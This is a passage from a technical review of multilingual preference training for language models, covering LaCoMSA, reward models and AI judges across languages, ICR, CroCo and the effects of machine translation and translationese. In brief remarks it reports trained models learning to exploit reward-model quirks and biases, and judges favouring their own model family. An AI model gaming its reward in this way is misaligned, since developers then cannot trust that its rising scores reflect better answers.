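*LaCoMSA* (Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen, 2026) measures agreement using the model's own representations instead of a translation or embedding model. These representations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes a text. Earlier research suggests that texts with the same meaning have similar representations in the middle layers, whatever their language, while the last layers prepare the words of a particular language.

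Tran and colleagues checked this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers to 100 questions. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and rises as answers to the same question form tighter, more separate groups. The score for English and German answers together was 0.35 in the middle layer and 0.22 in the last.

Their first method, multilingual self-alignment (MSA), samples ten English answers *ȳ*₁ to *ȳ*₁₀ and scores a target-language answer *y* by its average similarity to them:

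$$r(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(h_{15}(y),\, h_{15}(\bar{y}_i)\big)$$

Here *h*₁₅ is the representation at layer 15, the middle layer, and *N* is 10. Averaging over ten English answers limits the influence of a single odd one, much as CM-Align's vote does. The higher-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and training uses DPO with the likelihood term.

### How MSA came to reward English answers

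MSA has no term that accounts for an answer's language. The middle layer groups texts mainly by meaning, but some information about language remains, so an English answer to a Russian prompt has an advantage when it is compared with other English answers.

Such answers were available from the start, since the model answered only 71% of Russian test prompts in Russian before training. If every sample independently had a 29% chance of being in the wrong language, 97% of sets of ten would contain at least one such answer. The true share is probably lower, because some prompts are more likely than others to trigger English. Once DPO has made English answers more probable, the next round samples more of them, which strengthens the effect.

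The table shows results on X-AlpacaEval. The second and fourth columns give averages over Spanish, Russian, German and French. Win rates are length-controlled and measured against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Version | Answers in the right language, four languages (%) | Win rate, English (%) | Win rate, four languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.8 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| MSA, round 1 | 38.2 | 25.4 | 9.1 |
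| MSA, round 2 | 0.6 | 26.0 | 1.5 |
| LaCoMSA, round 1 | 84.0 | 26.0 | 17.1 |
| LaCoMSA, round 2 | 88.6 | 22.8 | 17.5 |

By the second round of MSA, the model had almost stopped answering in the target languages, and its win rate was below 2% in each. The same happened to a second Llama 3 chat model of the same size, though its Spanish win rate ended slightly higher, at 3.0%.

A multilingual version of MT-Bench, in which GPT-4o marks each answer out of 10, would have hidden the problem of answers in the wrong language. One round of MSA raised the average mark from 6.2 to 7.2. The Russian mark rose from 6.0 to 8.2 even though the share of answers in Russian fell from 57% to 30%. X-AlpacaEval is more likely to expose the problem because its judge is told that a good answer should normally be in the language of the prompt, and the competing GPT-4 Turbo answer usually is.

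### The LaCoMSA correction

LaCoMSA adds a language score from the last layer. For each language, Tran and colleagues average the last-layer representations of ordinary sentences to get a centre point *c*. The language score is positive when an answer lies closer to the centre of the target language, *c*ₜ, than to the English centre, *c*ₑ:

$$\phi(y) = \cos\big(h_{31}(y),\, c_t\big) - \cos\big(h_{31}(y),\, c_e\big)$$

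This score then adjusts the similarity from MSA:

$$r_{\text{LaCoMSA}}(y) = r(y)\cdot\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\phi(y) - r(y)]\big)^{\gamma}$$

α controls how sharply the weight responds to language, and γ controls how strongly the weight affects the result. Tran and colleagues set α to 0.5 and γ to 1, and the following invented example uses the same values.

| Answer to a Russian prompt | Similarity, *r* | Language score, φ | Weight | Adjusted score |
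|---|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 0.8 | −0.3 | σ(−0.55) = 0.37 | 0.29 |
| In Russian | 0.7 | +0.3 | σ(−0.20) = 0.45 | 0.32 |

MSA would choose the English answer, while LaCoMSA chooses the Russian one. But the correction is mild, and if the language scores were −0.1 and +0.1, the English answer would score higher, 0.31 to 0.30. The method works only if the last layer separates the two languages clearly enough to outweigh any English advantage in the middle layer.

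Raising α increases the effect of the language score, but it can also rank answers higher for being less similar to the English reference, because the formula subtracts the similarity *r* inside the weight. With α = 5, the English answer above would score almost nothing, but the Russian answer would score only 0.08, while another Russian answer with the same language score and a lower similarity of 0.5 would score 0.13. This can't happen at α = 0.5, where the adjusted score always rises with similarity if the language score stays the same.

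In practice, the correction reversed the collapse. Some of LaCoMSA's gain comes from answering in the right language more often, but a rough calculation suggests that most of it comes from better answers. If answers in the wrong language never win, the untrained model won about 14.5% of comparisons when it used the right language (11.0/0.758). At that rate, raising the share of right-language answers from 75.8% to 88.6% would lift the overall win rate from 11.0% to only 12.9%, but it rose to 17.5%.

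## Reward models, AI judges and human judges across languages

MAPO, CM-Align and LaCoMSA score an answer by comparing it with English answers to the same prompt. A reward model scores the answer directly, so a mistake in a particular English answer can't affect the score. But most reward models are trained on English preferences, so they are useful here only if those preferences carry over to other languages.

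### Why the order within a language is enough

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs. If the original model learned both Danish and English in pre-training, a Danish answer and its English translation have similar internal representations. A scoring layer trained only on English answers may therefore work on Danish ones too.

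The Danish scores may still be on a different scale. Suppose a reward model gives two English answers 8 and 5 but gives their exact Danish translations 4 and 2. This wouldn't affect DPO on the Danish prompt, because DPO uses only the order of the two Danish answers, which is the same as in English. The lower scores alone wouldn't affect PPO either, since adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change which answers PPO makes more likely. But the gap between the scores is narrower in Danish, so PPO would push less strongly towards the better answer.

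A scoring error does harm when it affects some Danish answers more than others, for example if answers with English-looking words receive higher scores. Comparing scores between languages is also risky. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that cross-language scores can favour answers in the same language as the reference answer, even when those answers are less informative. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compares scores for the same content in 23 languages, and its title indicates that lower-resource languages receive higher scores.

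### English reward models in other languages

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to improve a model's answers in another. They tested this on summarisation in six languages and on open-ended dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. Some tests used reinforcement learning, and others used best-of-*n*, where the model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training.

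Native or advanced speakers then compared the results with those of the SFT model. For the best language pair, they preferred the improved version in just over 70% of cases. These comparisons covered only some of the language pairs, with 100 or 250 examples each.

A reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one trained on human ratings in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a language model learns to exploit quirks of its reward model, such as extra points for certain words. A model writing Spanish rarely produces the English words that an English reward model overvalues. Their direct evidence is weak, because word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when reward models worked in their own language and 63% when they worked in another.

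The reward models were also not very accurate. In dialogue, some did worse than a rule that picks answers by length alone. They still improved the model, presumably because many of their errors cancelled out over many prompts. The ranking of source languages by reward model accuracy was almost unrelated to their ranking by the improvement they produced, with a correlation of 0.1.

*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) tested whether translating the preference data before training a reward model helps. Hong, Lee and colleagues trained some 3-billion-parameter reward models on 86,000 English pairs and others on machine translations of the same pairs. The table shows how often each model picked the better answer (%) on a translated version of RewardBench, an English test for reward models.

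| Test language | Llama 3.2, translated pairs | Llama 3.2, English pairs | Qwen2.5, translated pairs | Qwen2.5, English pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

Reward models trained on English pairs had the higher average score in every comparison, but the Llama version did poorly on ordinary chat questions in Chinese. It scored 54.7%, barely better than guessing, while the Llama model trained on translated pairs scored 68.7%. The English-trained model still had the higher Chinese average because it led by almost 27 points on reasoning, a category that includes a lot of program code.

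Hong and colleagues argue that the English pairs worked better because training on them changed the original model less. The model's representations of the same text in different languages stayed more distinct after training on English pairs than after training on the translations, and were least distinct after training on Korean pairs. Machine translation may also have damaged the other training sets. The experiment shows that the original English pairs are better than their machine translations, but it did not compare either with judgements by Korean or Chinese speakers.

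The English reward model's advantage partly carried over to DPO. Hong and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Scoring with an English reward model raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. It beat the reward model trained on translated pairs in three of the four languages and tied with it in Chinese.

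### M-RewardBench

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between English and other languages more widely. They translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate, removed badly translated or strongly English-specific prompts, and tested 25 models on about 2,900 pairs per language. Some were conventional reward models and some were AI judges, which read both answers and name the better one. Others were implicit reward models, which derive a score from how DPO changed a language model's probabilities.

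| Model | Type | Average accuracy, 23 languages (%) | Lowest language (%) | Change from English on chat (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | AI judge | 83.5 | 81.9 (Persian) | −1.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AI judge | 76.6 | 74.3 (Korean) | −0.6 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 76.2 | 64.0 (Hebrew) | −20.8 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Reward model | 70.5 | 60.5 (Greek) | −10.3 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Implicit | 68.1 | 57.5 (Persian) | −20.4 |

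AI judges scored an average of 3% lower outside English, while the other two types of reward model scored more than 8% lower. Among the ten best models, the drop was about six points on chat and safety but only about two on reasoning, where an answer is more often right or wrong. Reward models therefore transfer worst to other languages on open questions, where preference training depends on them.

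Part of the measured gap comes from the test itself. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower when Gureja and colleagues used a weaker translation system. GPT-4o scored 79.8% on their Chinese version of the test and 72.1% on Hong and colleagues' version, although differences in scoring may account for some of that difference.

The correct answers are also taken from the English labels. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with 80% to 87% of those labels at first and 94% to 98% after revision. By then, Gureja and colleagues had filtered the translations, but they had also discussed disagreements with the annotators and updated labels, so the later figures do not measure independent agreement.

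Newer models do much better. In CroCo, Zhang and colleagues measured 88.2% across the 23 languages for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained only on English preferences. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model used as a judge, reached 90.8%. The large gaps of 2024 are therefore out of date for the languages in the test. *Lost in Translation* (2026) extends this kind of test to 25 languages and to judges that also process images.

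Gureja and colleagues caution that nobody has established whether a high score on their test leads to better models after training. Wu and colleagues found a weak link between accuracy and usefulness in their experiments, which is a reason to take this caution seriously.

### ICR: a reward from English preference training

Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding (ICR), a later method by Yang and colleagues, scores answers with an implicit reward derived from a model trained with DPO on English preference pairs and the same model before that training. It therefore needs no separate reward model.

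Tülu 2's 20-point loss on chat suggests that such scores are unreliable with prompts in other languages. ICR keeps the answer in the target language but puts the prompt in English, where the model received its preference training. A short English instruction *p* before the prompt *x*ₑ tells the model to answer only in, say, Spanish, unless the prompt explicitly asks for another language. Without it, a Spanish answer to an English prompt would look like a mistake. The score is

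$$R(y) = \beta\,\Delta(y \mid p + x_e) - \alpha\,|y|$$

where Δ compares the English-trained model with its earlier copy and α is the penalty for each token of length. This invented example uses β = 0.1 and α = 0.005.

| Spanish answer | Tokens | Log-probability after English DPO | Log-probability before | Score without length penalty | Score with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | −120 | −130 | 1.0 | −0.50 |
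| B | 150 | −95 | −98 | 0.3 | −0.45 |

Answer B is more probable under both models, but English preference training raised the probability of A by more, so A has the higher score before the penalty. The penalty reverses the order because A is twice as long. Yang and colleagues set α so that chosen and rejected answers had nearly the same average length.

The main experiment used 3,000 English prompts translated into Spanish, Russian, German and French. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model generated ten answers per prompt in each language. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Training used DPO with the likelihood term and ran for two rounds.

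### Did the English prompt help?

Yang and colleagues compared four ways of scoring answers. They measured reward accuracy on 100 pairs of answers per language, as the share of pairs whose order matched GPT-4o's ranking.

| Score | English (%) | Average of the other four languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ICR: English prompt, original answer | 71 | 65 |
| Target-language prompt, original answer | 71 | 56 |
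| English prompt, answer translated into English | 71 | 47 |
| Reward model trained on human votes | 65 | 62 |

The English prompt made a clear difference. Translating the answer as well reduced accuracy to about chance, and one round of training on those scores made the model worse in every language except English. Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorts the answers. The scores may also suffer because they depend on exact wording, which translation changes.

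On X-AlpacaEval, ICR raised the average length-controlled win rate from 12.3% to 16.5% and then 18.2%. The uncorrected rate rose much further, from 13.7% to 26.4%, because the model's answers became about a third longer despite the penalty. In a separate run, the uncorrected rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali, from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai.

In the same experiment, DPO on English pairs alone raised the model's average length-controlled win rate in the other four languages from 4.7% to 11.0%. ICR then raised it to 17.5%, a similar gain.

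### CroCo: choosing a rejected answer that is bad but not broken

ICR pairs the best-scoring answer with the worst. CroCo, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in May 2026, avoids the very worst because it may be too easy to recognise as bad. It extends an English method to other languages in four steps:

1. A translation model puts 20,000 English prompts into each target language.
2. The model in training writes 64 answers to each prompt.
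3. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores them, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one.
4. The rejected answer is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average for that prompt.

Suppose the 64 answers to a Danish prompt average 10 points with a standard deviation of 6. The highest score is 22, and the three lowest are 1, −3 and −8. The target is 10 − 2 × 6 = −2, so the answer scoring −3 becomes the rejected one and the answer scoring −8 is not used. If the reward model scored every Danish answer four points lower, the target would also fall by four and the pair would be the same.

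If the scores follow a bell curve, only one or two of the 64 answers fall more than two standard deviations below the average, so the rejected answer is still usually among the lowest few. The rule's main effect is to exclude outliers.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the reward model only needs to rank answers consistently within each language. Their single-language runs test this directly, but their multilingual run seems to have paired answers in different languages. An appendix describes such pairs and reports how often each language supplied the chosen and the rejected answer. Score differences between languages probably did little harm, since EuroLLM-9B's averages differed by at most 0.9 points, compared with a typical spread of about 6.

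Mixed pairs can also teach a model which language to use, as CLO's pairs do. In the main run, the prompt was in the language of the chosen answer. When it was in the language of the rejected answer, average test scores fell below those of the untrained model in six of seven languages. The largest drop was 4.7 points, in French.

### CroCo's gains and the second judge

Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model on English and six other European languages. On EuroEval, which tests areas such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, the multilingual version of EuroLLM-9B gained up to 1.2 points in five languages, stayed level in Dutch and lost 1.3 points in Italian. The Aya model's scores hardly changed. The paper's text reports gains in 11 of 14 settings, but its table shows seven gains and seven losses, none larger than 0.6 points.

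The gains on open-ended requests were larger. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) of each trained model against its own base model on m-ArenaHard 2.1, which has 498 prompts per language. A single result can vary by about five points by chance.

| Language | EuroLLM-9B, Qwen judge | EuroLLM-9B, Magistral judge | Aya 3B, Qwen judge | Aya 3B, Magistral judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 53.8 | 51.1 | 61.0 | 49.3 |
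| Dutch | 58.4 | 55.2 | 66.3 | 53.7 |
| English | 54.9 | 56.9 | 55.5 | 47.4 |
| French | 58.3 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| German | 56.8 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Italian | 54.5 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 50.4 |
| Spanish | 57.0 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 54.9 |
| Average | 56.2 | 54.2 | 61.0 | 51.8 |

The Qwen judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is from the same family as the model that the Skywork reward model is built on, while Magistral-Small-2509 comes from Mistral. With Magistral as judge, the Aya model's average lead over its base shrinks from 11.0 points to 1.8.

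Magistral may simply be a worse judge, since it scored 78.9% on M-RewardBench against Qwen's 90.8%. Random errors pull a win rate towards 50%, so if a judge is right with probability *a*, a true lead of *d* points appears as (2*a* − 1)*d*. Using the M-RewardBench accuracies for *a*, we can predict the leads under Magistral from those under Qwen. The predicted lead for EuroLLM-9B is 4.4 points, very close to the actual 4.2, but the predicted lead for Aya is 7.8, far above the actual 1.8.

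The Qwen judge therefore seems to have favoured the trained Aya model for some reason other than random error. An obvious possible cause is a bias shared by the judge and the Qwen-based reward model, though it would have to affect Aya's answers much more than EuroLLM's. The calculation is rough, because accuracy on M-RewardBench may differ from accuracy on these answers.

Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found in *TOWER+* that reward models built on Gemma 2 tended to overrate answers from Gemma 2 models. They switched to a reward model built on Llama 3, which showed no such preference for answers from Llama 3 models.

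CroCo also improved EuroLLM-9B in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when the model was trained on each language separately, according to the Qwen judge. M-RewardBench does not cover these four languages or Danish, so its accuracy figures do not measure how well the reward model or the judges work in them.

### On-policy and online training

To test how much on-policy data matters, Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs of Aya's answers. The model gained an average of 0.2 points on EuroEval across seven languages, compared with 0.4 when trained on its own answers. They take this to confirm that the source of the answers matters more than their quality. But the difference is small, and Aya is a smaller model whose answers scored lower, so the test changed both the source and the quality of the answers.

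Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score on the Danish tests, while ordinary DPO gained about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that the model learns to exploit the reward model's biases when it keeps optimising against live scores. The online run used 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, and they call the result suggestive.

Pairs in the target language were not always necessary. EuroLLM-9B gained 1.8 points in Danish after training on English pairs alone, compared with 1.0 after training on Danish pairs. Training on target-language pairs produced larger gains in four of the six languages, but the only large difference was in Italian, where the score is based on three datasets.

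### Preferences from people

Yang and colleagues compared ICR with a reward model trained on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers to their own questions in any language. Outside English, GPT-4o's judgements matched 62% of that model's rankings and 65% of ICR's, a difference that chance could explain. Judged by GPT-4o, a score derived from English preferences therefore did about as well as one learned from multilingual human votes, though people might have ranked the two differently.

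Rei and colleagues used more specialised human judgements to train Tower+, a family of models with 2, 9 and 72 billion parameters for translation and general chat. Professional linguists had corrected translations by an earlier Tower model, and each correction became the chosen answer, with the original as the rejected one. The linguists had also compared alternative translations directly.

A correction is informative because the linguist changes only what is wrong, so the pair isolates the fault. But the two answers are then very similar, and Razin and colleagues found that training on similar answers with DPO can lower the probability of the chosen one. Rei and colleagues report that DPO improved translation little or not at all. They instead used weighted preference optimisation, a variant that gives more weight to pairs the current model is likely to write. They don't say whether similarity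 between the answers explains DPO's results.

The linguists' preferences cover only translation. For general requests, even Tower+ relied on a reward model to choose between answers.

### How often AI judges agree with native speakers

Human judgements are less consistent than a label of "chosen" or "rejected" suggests. Wu and colleagues checked two AI judges against people who compared the same pairs of answers. The last column gives the agreement between two people on summaries, from the dataset's own figures.

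| Task and language | PaLM 2-L agrees with people (%) | GPT-4 agrees with people (%) | People agree with each other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, English | 65 | 69 | 63 |
| Summaries, Spanish | 66 | 62 | 67 |
| Dialogue, English | 69 | 59 | – |
| Dialogue, Spanish | 62 | 60 | – |

For summaries, the judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Other studies of dialogue found that people agreed with each other 63% to 66% of the time, so ICR's reward accuracy of 65% may be close to what a second human judge would achieve on such rankings.

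Spanish is a favourable case. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of AI judges, summarises a comparison of AI and human judgements in several Indian languages. When judges chose between two answers, agreement averaged 0.49 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two verdicts were equally common, that would mean agreeing about 75% of the time. Agreement was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. It dropped when judges marked single answers, especially in Bengali and Odia. The review also lists work that used an AI judge in several languages without any human check.

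This weakens the Bengali results for CRPO, LIDR and ICR, which all come from AI judges. The judges in the review may be older than gpt-5-chat, which evaluated CRPO, but even a high score on M-RewardBench wouldn't show that a model judges Bengali reliably. The benchmark measures whether a model reproduces English preferences after translation, so a judge could score almost perfectly and still miss problems a Bengali reader would notice first, such as an oddly formal greeting.

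The danger is greatest when the reward model and the judge miss the same things. If neither can tell idiomatic Danish from stilted Danish, the reward does not favour idiomatic Danish, and the judge may score a model higher for more detailed answers even as its Danish becomes more stilted. Using a judge from another company removes a bias towards one family of models, but both companies may have trained their models mainly on English. Tran and colleagues raise a similar objection to ICR, that a reward from an English-centred model may pass on that model's limitations.

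Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they included no human evaluation, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the multilingual ability of OpenAI's models. Even a small human evaluation would be useful. Wu and colleagues used 250 comparisons for each language pair in their reinforcement learning tests. That many would be enough to tell whether Danish speakers share the Qwen judge's 61% preference for the trained Aya model or see no difference, as Magistral's 49% implies.

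## How much translation quality matters

A judge that overlooks stilted Bengali does the most harm when the training data contains it, and machine translation is a likely source. Some translation errors never reach the model's answers, and the effect of an error depends on whether it is in a prompt, an answer or a score.

### Errors in prompts, answers and scores

A translation error in a prompt changes the question, as when "What should I do about a cold?" becomes a question about cold weather. In CroCo, the model answers the translated prompt and a reward model ranks those answers, so the pair still teaches the model to prefer good advice about warm clothes to bad advice. The error does more damage when the ranking comes from an English anchor, because the anchor answers the original question. If a mistranslated arithmetic problem has a different solution in Thai, MAPO and CM-Align will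 compare the Thai solutions with the English solution to the original problem, and can label a correct Thai solution as the rejected answer.

When a chosen answer contains an error, the model learns the error. Pokharel and colleagues give a German example about a man whose enemies condemned him as a coward and turncoat. The machine translation left "turncoat" in English ("Feigling und Turncoat"), and the corrected version has "Verräter". If a pair used the uncorrected sentence as its chosen answer, the likelihood term would train the model to write "Turncoat" in German.

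An error in a score affects DPO only if it reverses the order of two answers. The two Chinese solutions to the mashed-potato problem had published scores of 2.65 and 0.97, where lower is better. A weaker translation model that added 0.5 to both scores would produce the same preference pair. If it raised only the correct solution's score, it would have to add more than 1.68 to reverse their order.

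### Changing the translation model in MAPO

She et al. tested this tolerance by training MetaMathOctopus-7B for one round with scores from three translation models. The table shows average accuracy (%) over ten languages.

| Translation model used for scoring | MSVAMP | MGSM |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.0 | 45.5 |
| mBART, 600 million parameters | 59.9 | 49.6 |
| NLLB, 600 million parameters | 61.1 | 48.9 |
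| M2M100, 1.2 billion parameters | 61.4 | 49.3 |

The model with the lowest result on MSVAMP had the highest on MGSM, so these small differences don't show that one translation model is better than another. In a separate experiment, training MathOctopus-7B with any of three sizes of NLLB, including the versions with 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters, improved its results in all ten languages.

All five translation models are competent multilingual systems, so the experiments don't show how poor a translation model can be before the method fails. They also vary only the model used for scoring, since ChatGPT translated the questions throughout.

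Mathematics is an easy case because much of a solution is the same in every language. The correct Chinese solution to the mashed-potato problem contains "182+166=348", as the English one does. A translation model can predict those tokens by copying them, even if it handles the surrounding Chinese badly. It can't rely on copying for an answer about insomnia, where a single verb that it has to know may determine whether the answer recommends avoiding coffee in the evening or drinking it.

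The evidence from open-ended text is less direct. In the ICR experiments, Yang and colleagues got worse results outside English when they translated answers before scoring them. The English pairs were the same in every run, so the decline came from the pairs in the other languages. They tested only one translation set-up, so the results don't show whether better translation would have helped.

Two experiments that did vary translation quality, one with M-RewardBench and one with LIDR in Thai, Bengali and Swahili, found only small effects.

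### What translationese looks like

A translation can keep the meaning and still sound wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Literalism*, attribute this problem, called translationese, to translating phrases or sentence structures too literally. One model translated the German "mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen" as "gain more quality of life", where an English writer would say "improve the quality of life". In another example, the Chinese translation of "suffer night blindness" used a literal verb for "suffer" that speakers don't normally use for an illness.

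Li and colleagues had three expert translators mark passages that showed translationese in translations from English into Chinese and from German into English. Five models produced the translations, two of them also with alternative prompts. A document counted as having significant translationese if the marked passages made up more than 20% of it. On average, 45% of the Chinese translations and 51% of the English ones exceeded that threshold.

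With an ordinary prompt, the share for Chinese ranged from 36% for ALMA-13B, a specialised translation model, to 76% for Mistral-7B, a chat model. Telling GPT-4 to write naturally didn't reliably help; in one comparison, the share rose from 50% to 53%. Asking it to polish its own translation as a second step worked better, lowering the share from 43% to 25%.

Li and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the data used to train models to translate. In a sample of one widely used training set, 40% of the Chinese examples and 34% of the English ones exceeded the same 20% threshold. A model trained on them may learn to follow the source closely when translating, even if it writes natural Chinese when answering a question directly. This is a particular concern for LIDR, which has the model translate its English answers and then trains it to prefer the translations.

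### Fluency after training on translated answers

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) had native speakers judge how training on translated answers affects a model's Norwegian. They took an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on a lot of Norwegian text and trained it further in two ways on the same prompts.

One version was trained through SFT on English answers that the 72-billion-parameter Tower+ had translated into Norwegian. The other was trained through reinforcement learning on its own answers and never on translated ones. It generated eight answers to each translated prompt, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model scored them using the original English answer as a guide.

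Five native speakers compared the fluency of the two models' answers and preferred the reinforcement learning version in 67.5% of comparisons. The judge's instructions covered general quality, such as correctness and safety, but not fluency, and the judge itself didn't write fluent Norwegian. Samuel and colleagues conclude that a model can keep the fluency it gained in pre-training if it never trains on unnatural answers. They also warn against including even small amounts of translated answers.

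This supports using translation for prompts and scores, as MAPO, CM-Align and CroCo do, rather than for answers. However, the experiment changed the training method as well as the text, so SFT itself may account for some of the difference. It also used a model pre-trained on plenty of native Norwegian text, whereas a model trained on little Irish has less fluency to preserve.

### Whether judges penalise translationese

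LLM judges would reveal the damage from translation if they marked down translationese. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* tested whether GPT-4o does this in 30 languages, using 200 examples in each. The judge compared a human-written text with a version of it that had been machine-translated into another language and back. Each pair appeared in both orders, and only consistent verdicts counted.

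The paper defines the severity of the bias as the share of those verdicts that favour the machine-made version. GPT-4o showed little bias in languages with plenty of training text, but much more in languages where such text is scarce. Its errors in these languages may include missed changes in meaning, since translating a text twice can distort its content as well as its style.

A judge with no preference would score 0.5 on this measure, so a judge can have a positive severity without preferring translationese overall. One judge trained with ordinary SFT scored 0.247, choosing the human text in about 75% of consistent verdicts. The clearest finding is that GPT-4o penalises translationese less in low-resource languages.

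Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They measured how predictable translations were to Llama-3.1-8B, without showing it the source text. The perplexity of "gain more quality of life" was 620, compared with 28 for "improve the quality of life", and translations with more marked passages generally had higher perplexity. The languages were Chinese and English, and the model was trained on a lot of native text in both. In Swedish, by contrast, language models mostly preferred machine translations to human ones. A model may need to be trained on a lot of text in a language before it can detect unnatural phrasing.

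The study of GPT-4o also found that the judge tended to favour texts whose internal representations were closer to English, and texts that were easier to predict from their English translation. This is only a correlation, but it matters because some rewards use similar quantities. MSA rewards similarity to English answers in the model's middle layer. The reversed version of MAPO's formula would reward answers that are easy to predict from the English answer. Both could therefore favour translationese even when no answer in the training data is a translation.

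The proposed remedy, DIBJudge, trains a judge with two internal representations, one for the information needed to assess quality and one for the two English-related traits. The judge then uses only the first. This lowered the severity from 0.247 to 0.083. An 8-billion-parameter version also scored 91.4% on M-RewardBench, against 88.6% for a judge built on the same model and trained on the same data. That benchmark compares translated answers with each other, so the higher score doesn't by itself show that the judge recognises native writing.

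### CroCo's translation experiments

CroCo translates only the prompts, and the model writes its own answers. To test whether translating the prompts was worthwhile, Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B either on English data alone or on data in one target language. They compared CroCo with SFT on the answers from the original dataset and with SFT on the model's own highest-scoring answers. The table shows the change in the target-language EuroEval score, in points.

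| Target language | SFT on dataset answers: English | SFT on dataset answers: translated | SFT on own best answers: English | SFT on own best answers: target language | CroCo: English | CroCo: target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | −1.2 | −5.3 | +1.8 | +0.1 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| German | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −2.0 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Spanish | −1.0 | −2.9 | +0.3 | −1.7 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
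| French | −2.7 | −2.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Italian | −4.7 | −7.6 | −2.9 | +1.2 | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| Dutch | −1.6 | −3.9 | −0.7 | −1.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Average | −1.8 | −3.6 | −0.2 | −0.9 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that preference pairs benefit from translation because the gap between two answers remains informative even when translation makes both worse. But the model wrote the answers in CroCo's pairs itself. A simpler explanation is that translation errors could therefore enter only through the prompts.

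The middle columns support this. Replacing translated answers with the model's own reduced the average drop in scores from 3.6 points to 0.9, even before switching from SFT to DPO. Part of that improvement may come from using on-policy data, since SFT on the original English answers also lowered the scores.

Without Italian, CroCo's average gain was 0.6 points with English pairs and 0.3 with target-language pairs. EuroEval scores are also weak evidence of whether a model writes natural Italian.

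In the experiment on prompt language, writing the prompt in the same language as the chosen answer raised the average score over seven languages by 0.4 points. Choosing the prompt's language at random lowered the score by 0.6 points, and using the rejected answer's language lowered it by 0.9. Using the rejected answer's language trains the model to answer in a different language from the user's, so the result shows the importance of matching languages rather than of accurate translation.

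Italian was again the exception. Its score fell by 1.3 points with the arrangement that worked best for the other languages and rose by 7.3 with the one that worked worst for them. Swings this large are a good reason not to rely on the Italian gain in the table. Zhang and colleagues used only one translation system, TranslateGemma-27B, so they can't say how much a better or worse one would have changed the results.

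### Low-resource languages

Translation quality is hard to measure for the languages where it is likely to be lowest. GPT-4's estimates of what LIDR's answers lose in translation don't cover any low-resource languages. *ExTrans* (2025), a paper on training translation models, cites evidence that DeepSeek's models agree with human ratings much better for Chinese–English translation than for other directions. Its method therefore rewards translation quality only from English into Chinese, and uses language detection instead of a quality score for other directions.

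The open-ended results suggest that the methods work least well in the languages where people need them most. In Swahili and Bengali, DPO on translated pairs did worse than SFT, and LIDR gained at most a few points. Poor translation can't fully explain this, because LIDR did little better with Google's translations.

MAPO shows the opposite pattern. On MSVAMP, all five models improved more in Bengali than they did on average across the ten languages, and four also did so in Swahili. MathOctopus-7B rose from 39.4% to 56.0% in Swahili. But these models had already trained on solutions in both languages, and mathematics is relatively easy to translate. So a developer can expect translation-based scoring to work for Swahili arithmetic, but these results don't show that translated answers would teach a model to give good advice in Swahili.

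### Filtering and post-editing

The easiest remedy is to discard bad translations. GEMBA, a method by Kocmi and Federmann, prompts a language model to score a translation against its source without needing a human reference translation. A developer could translate a set of preference pairs, score every answer and remove those below a threshold.

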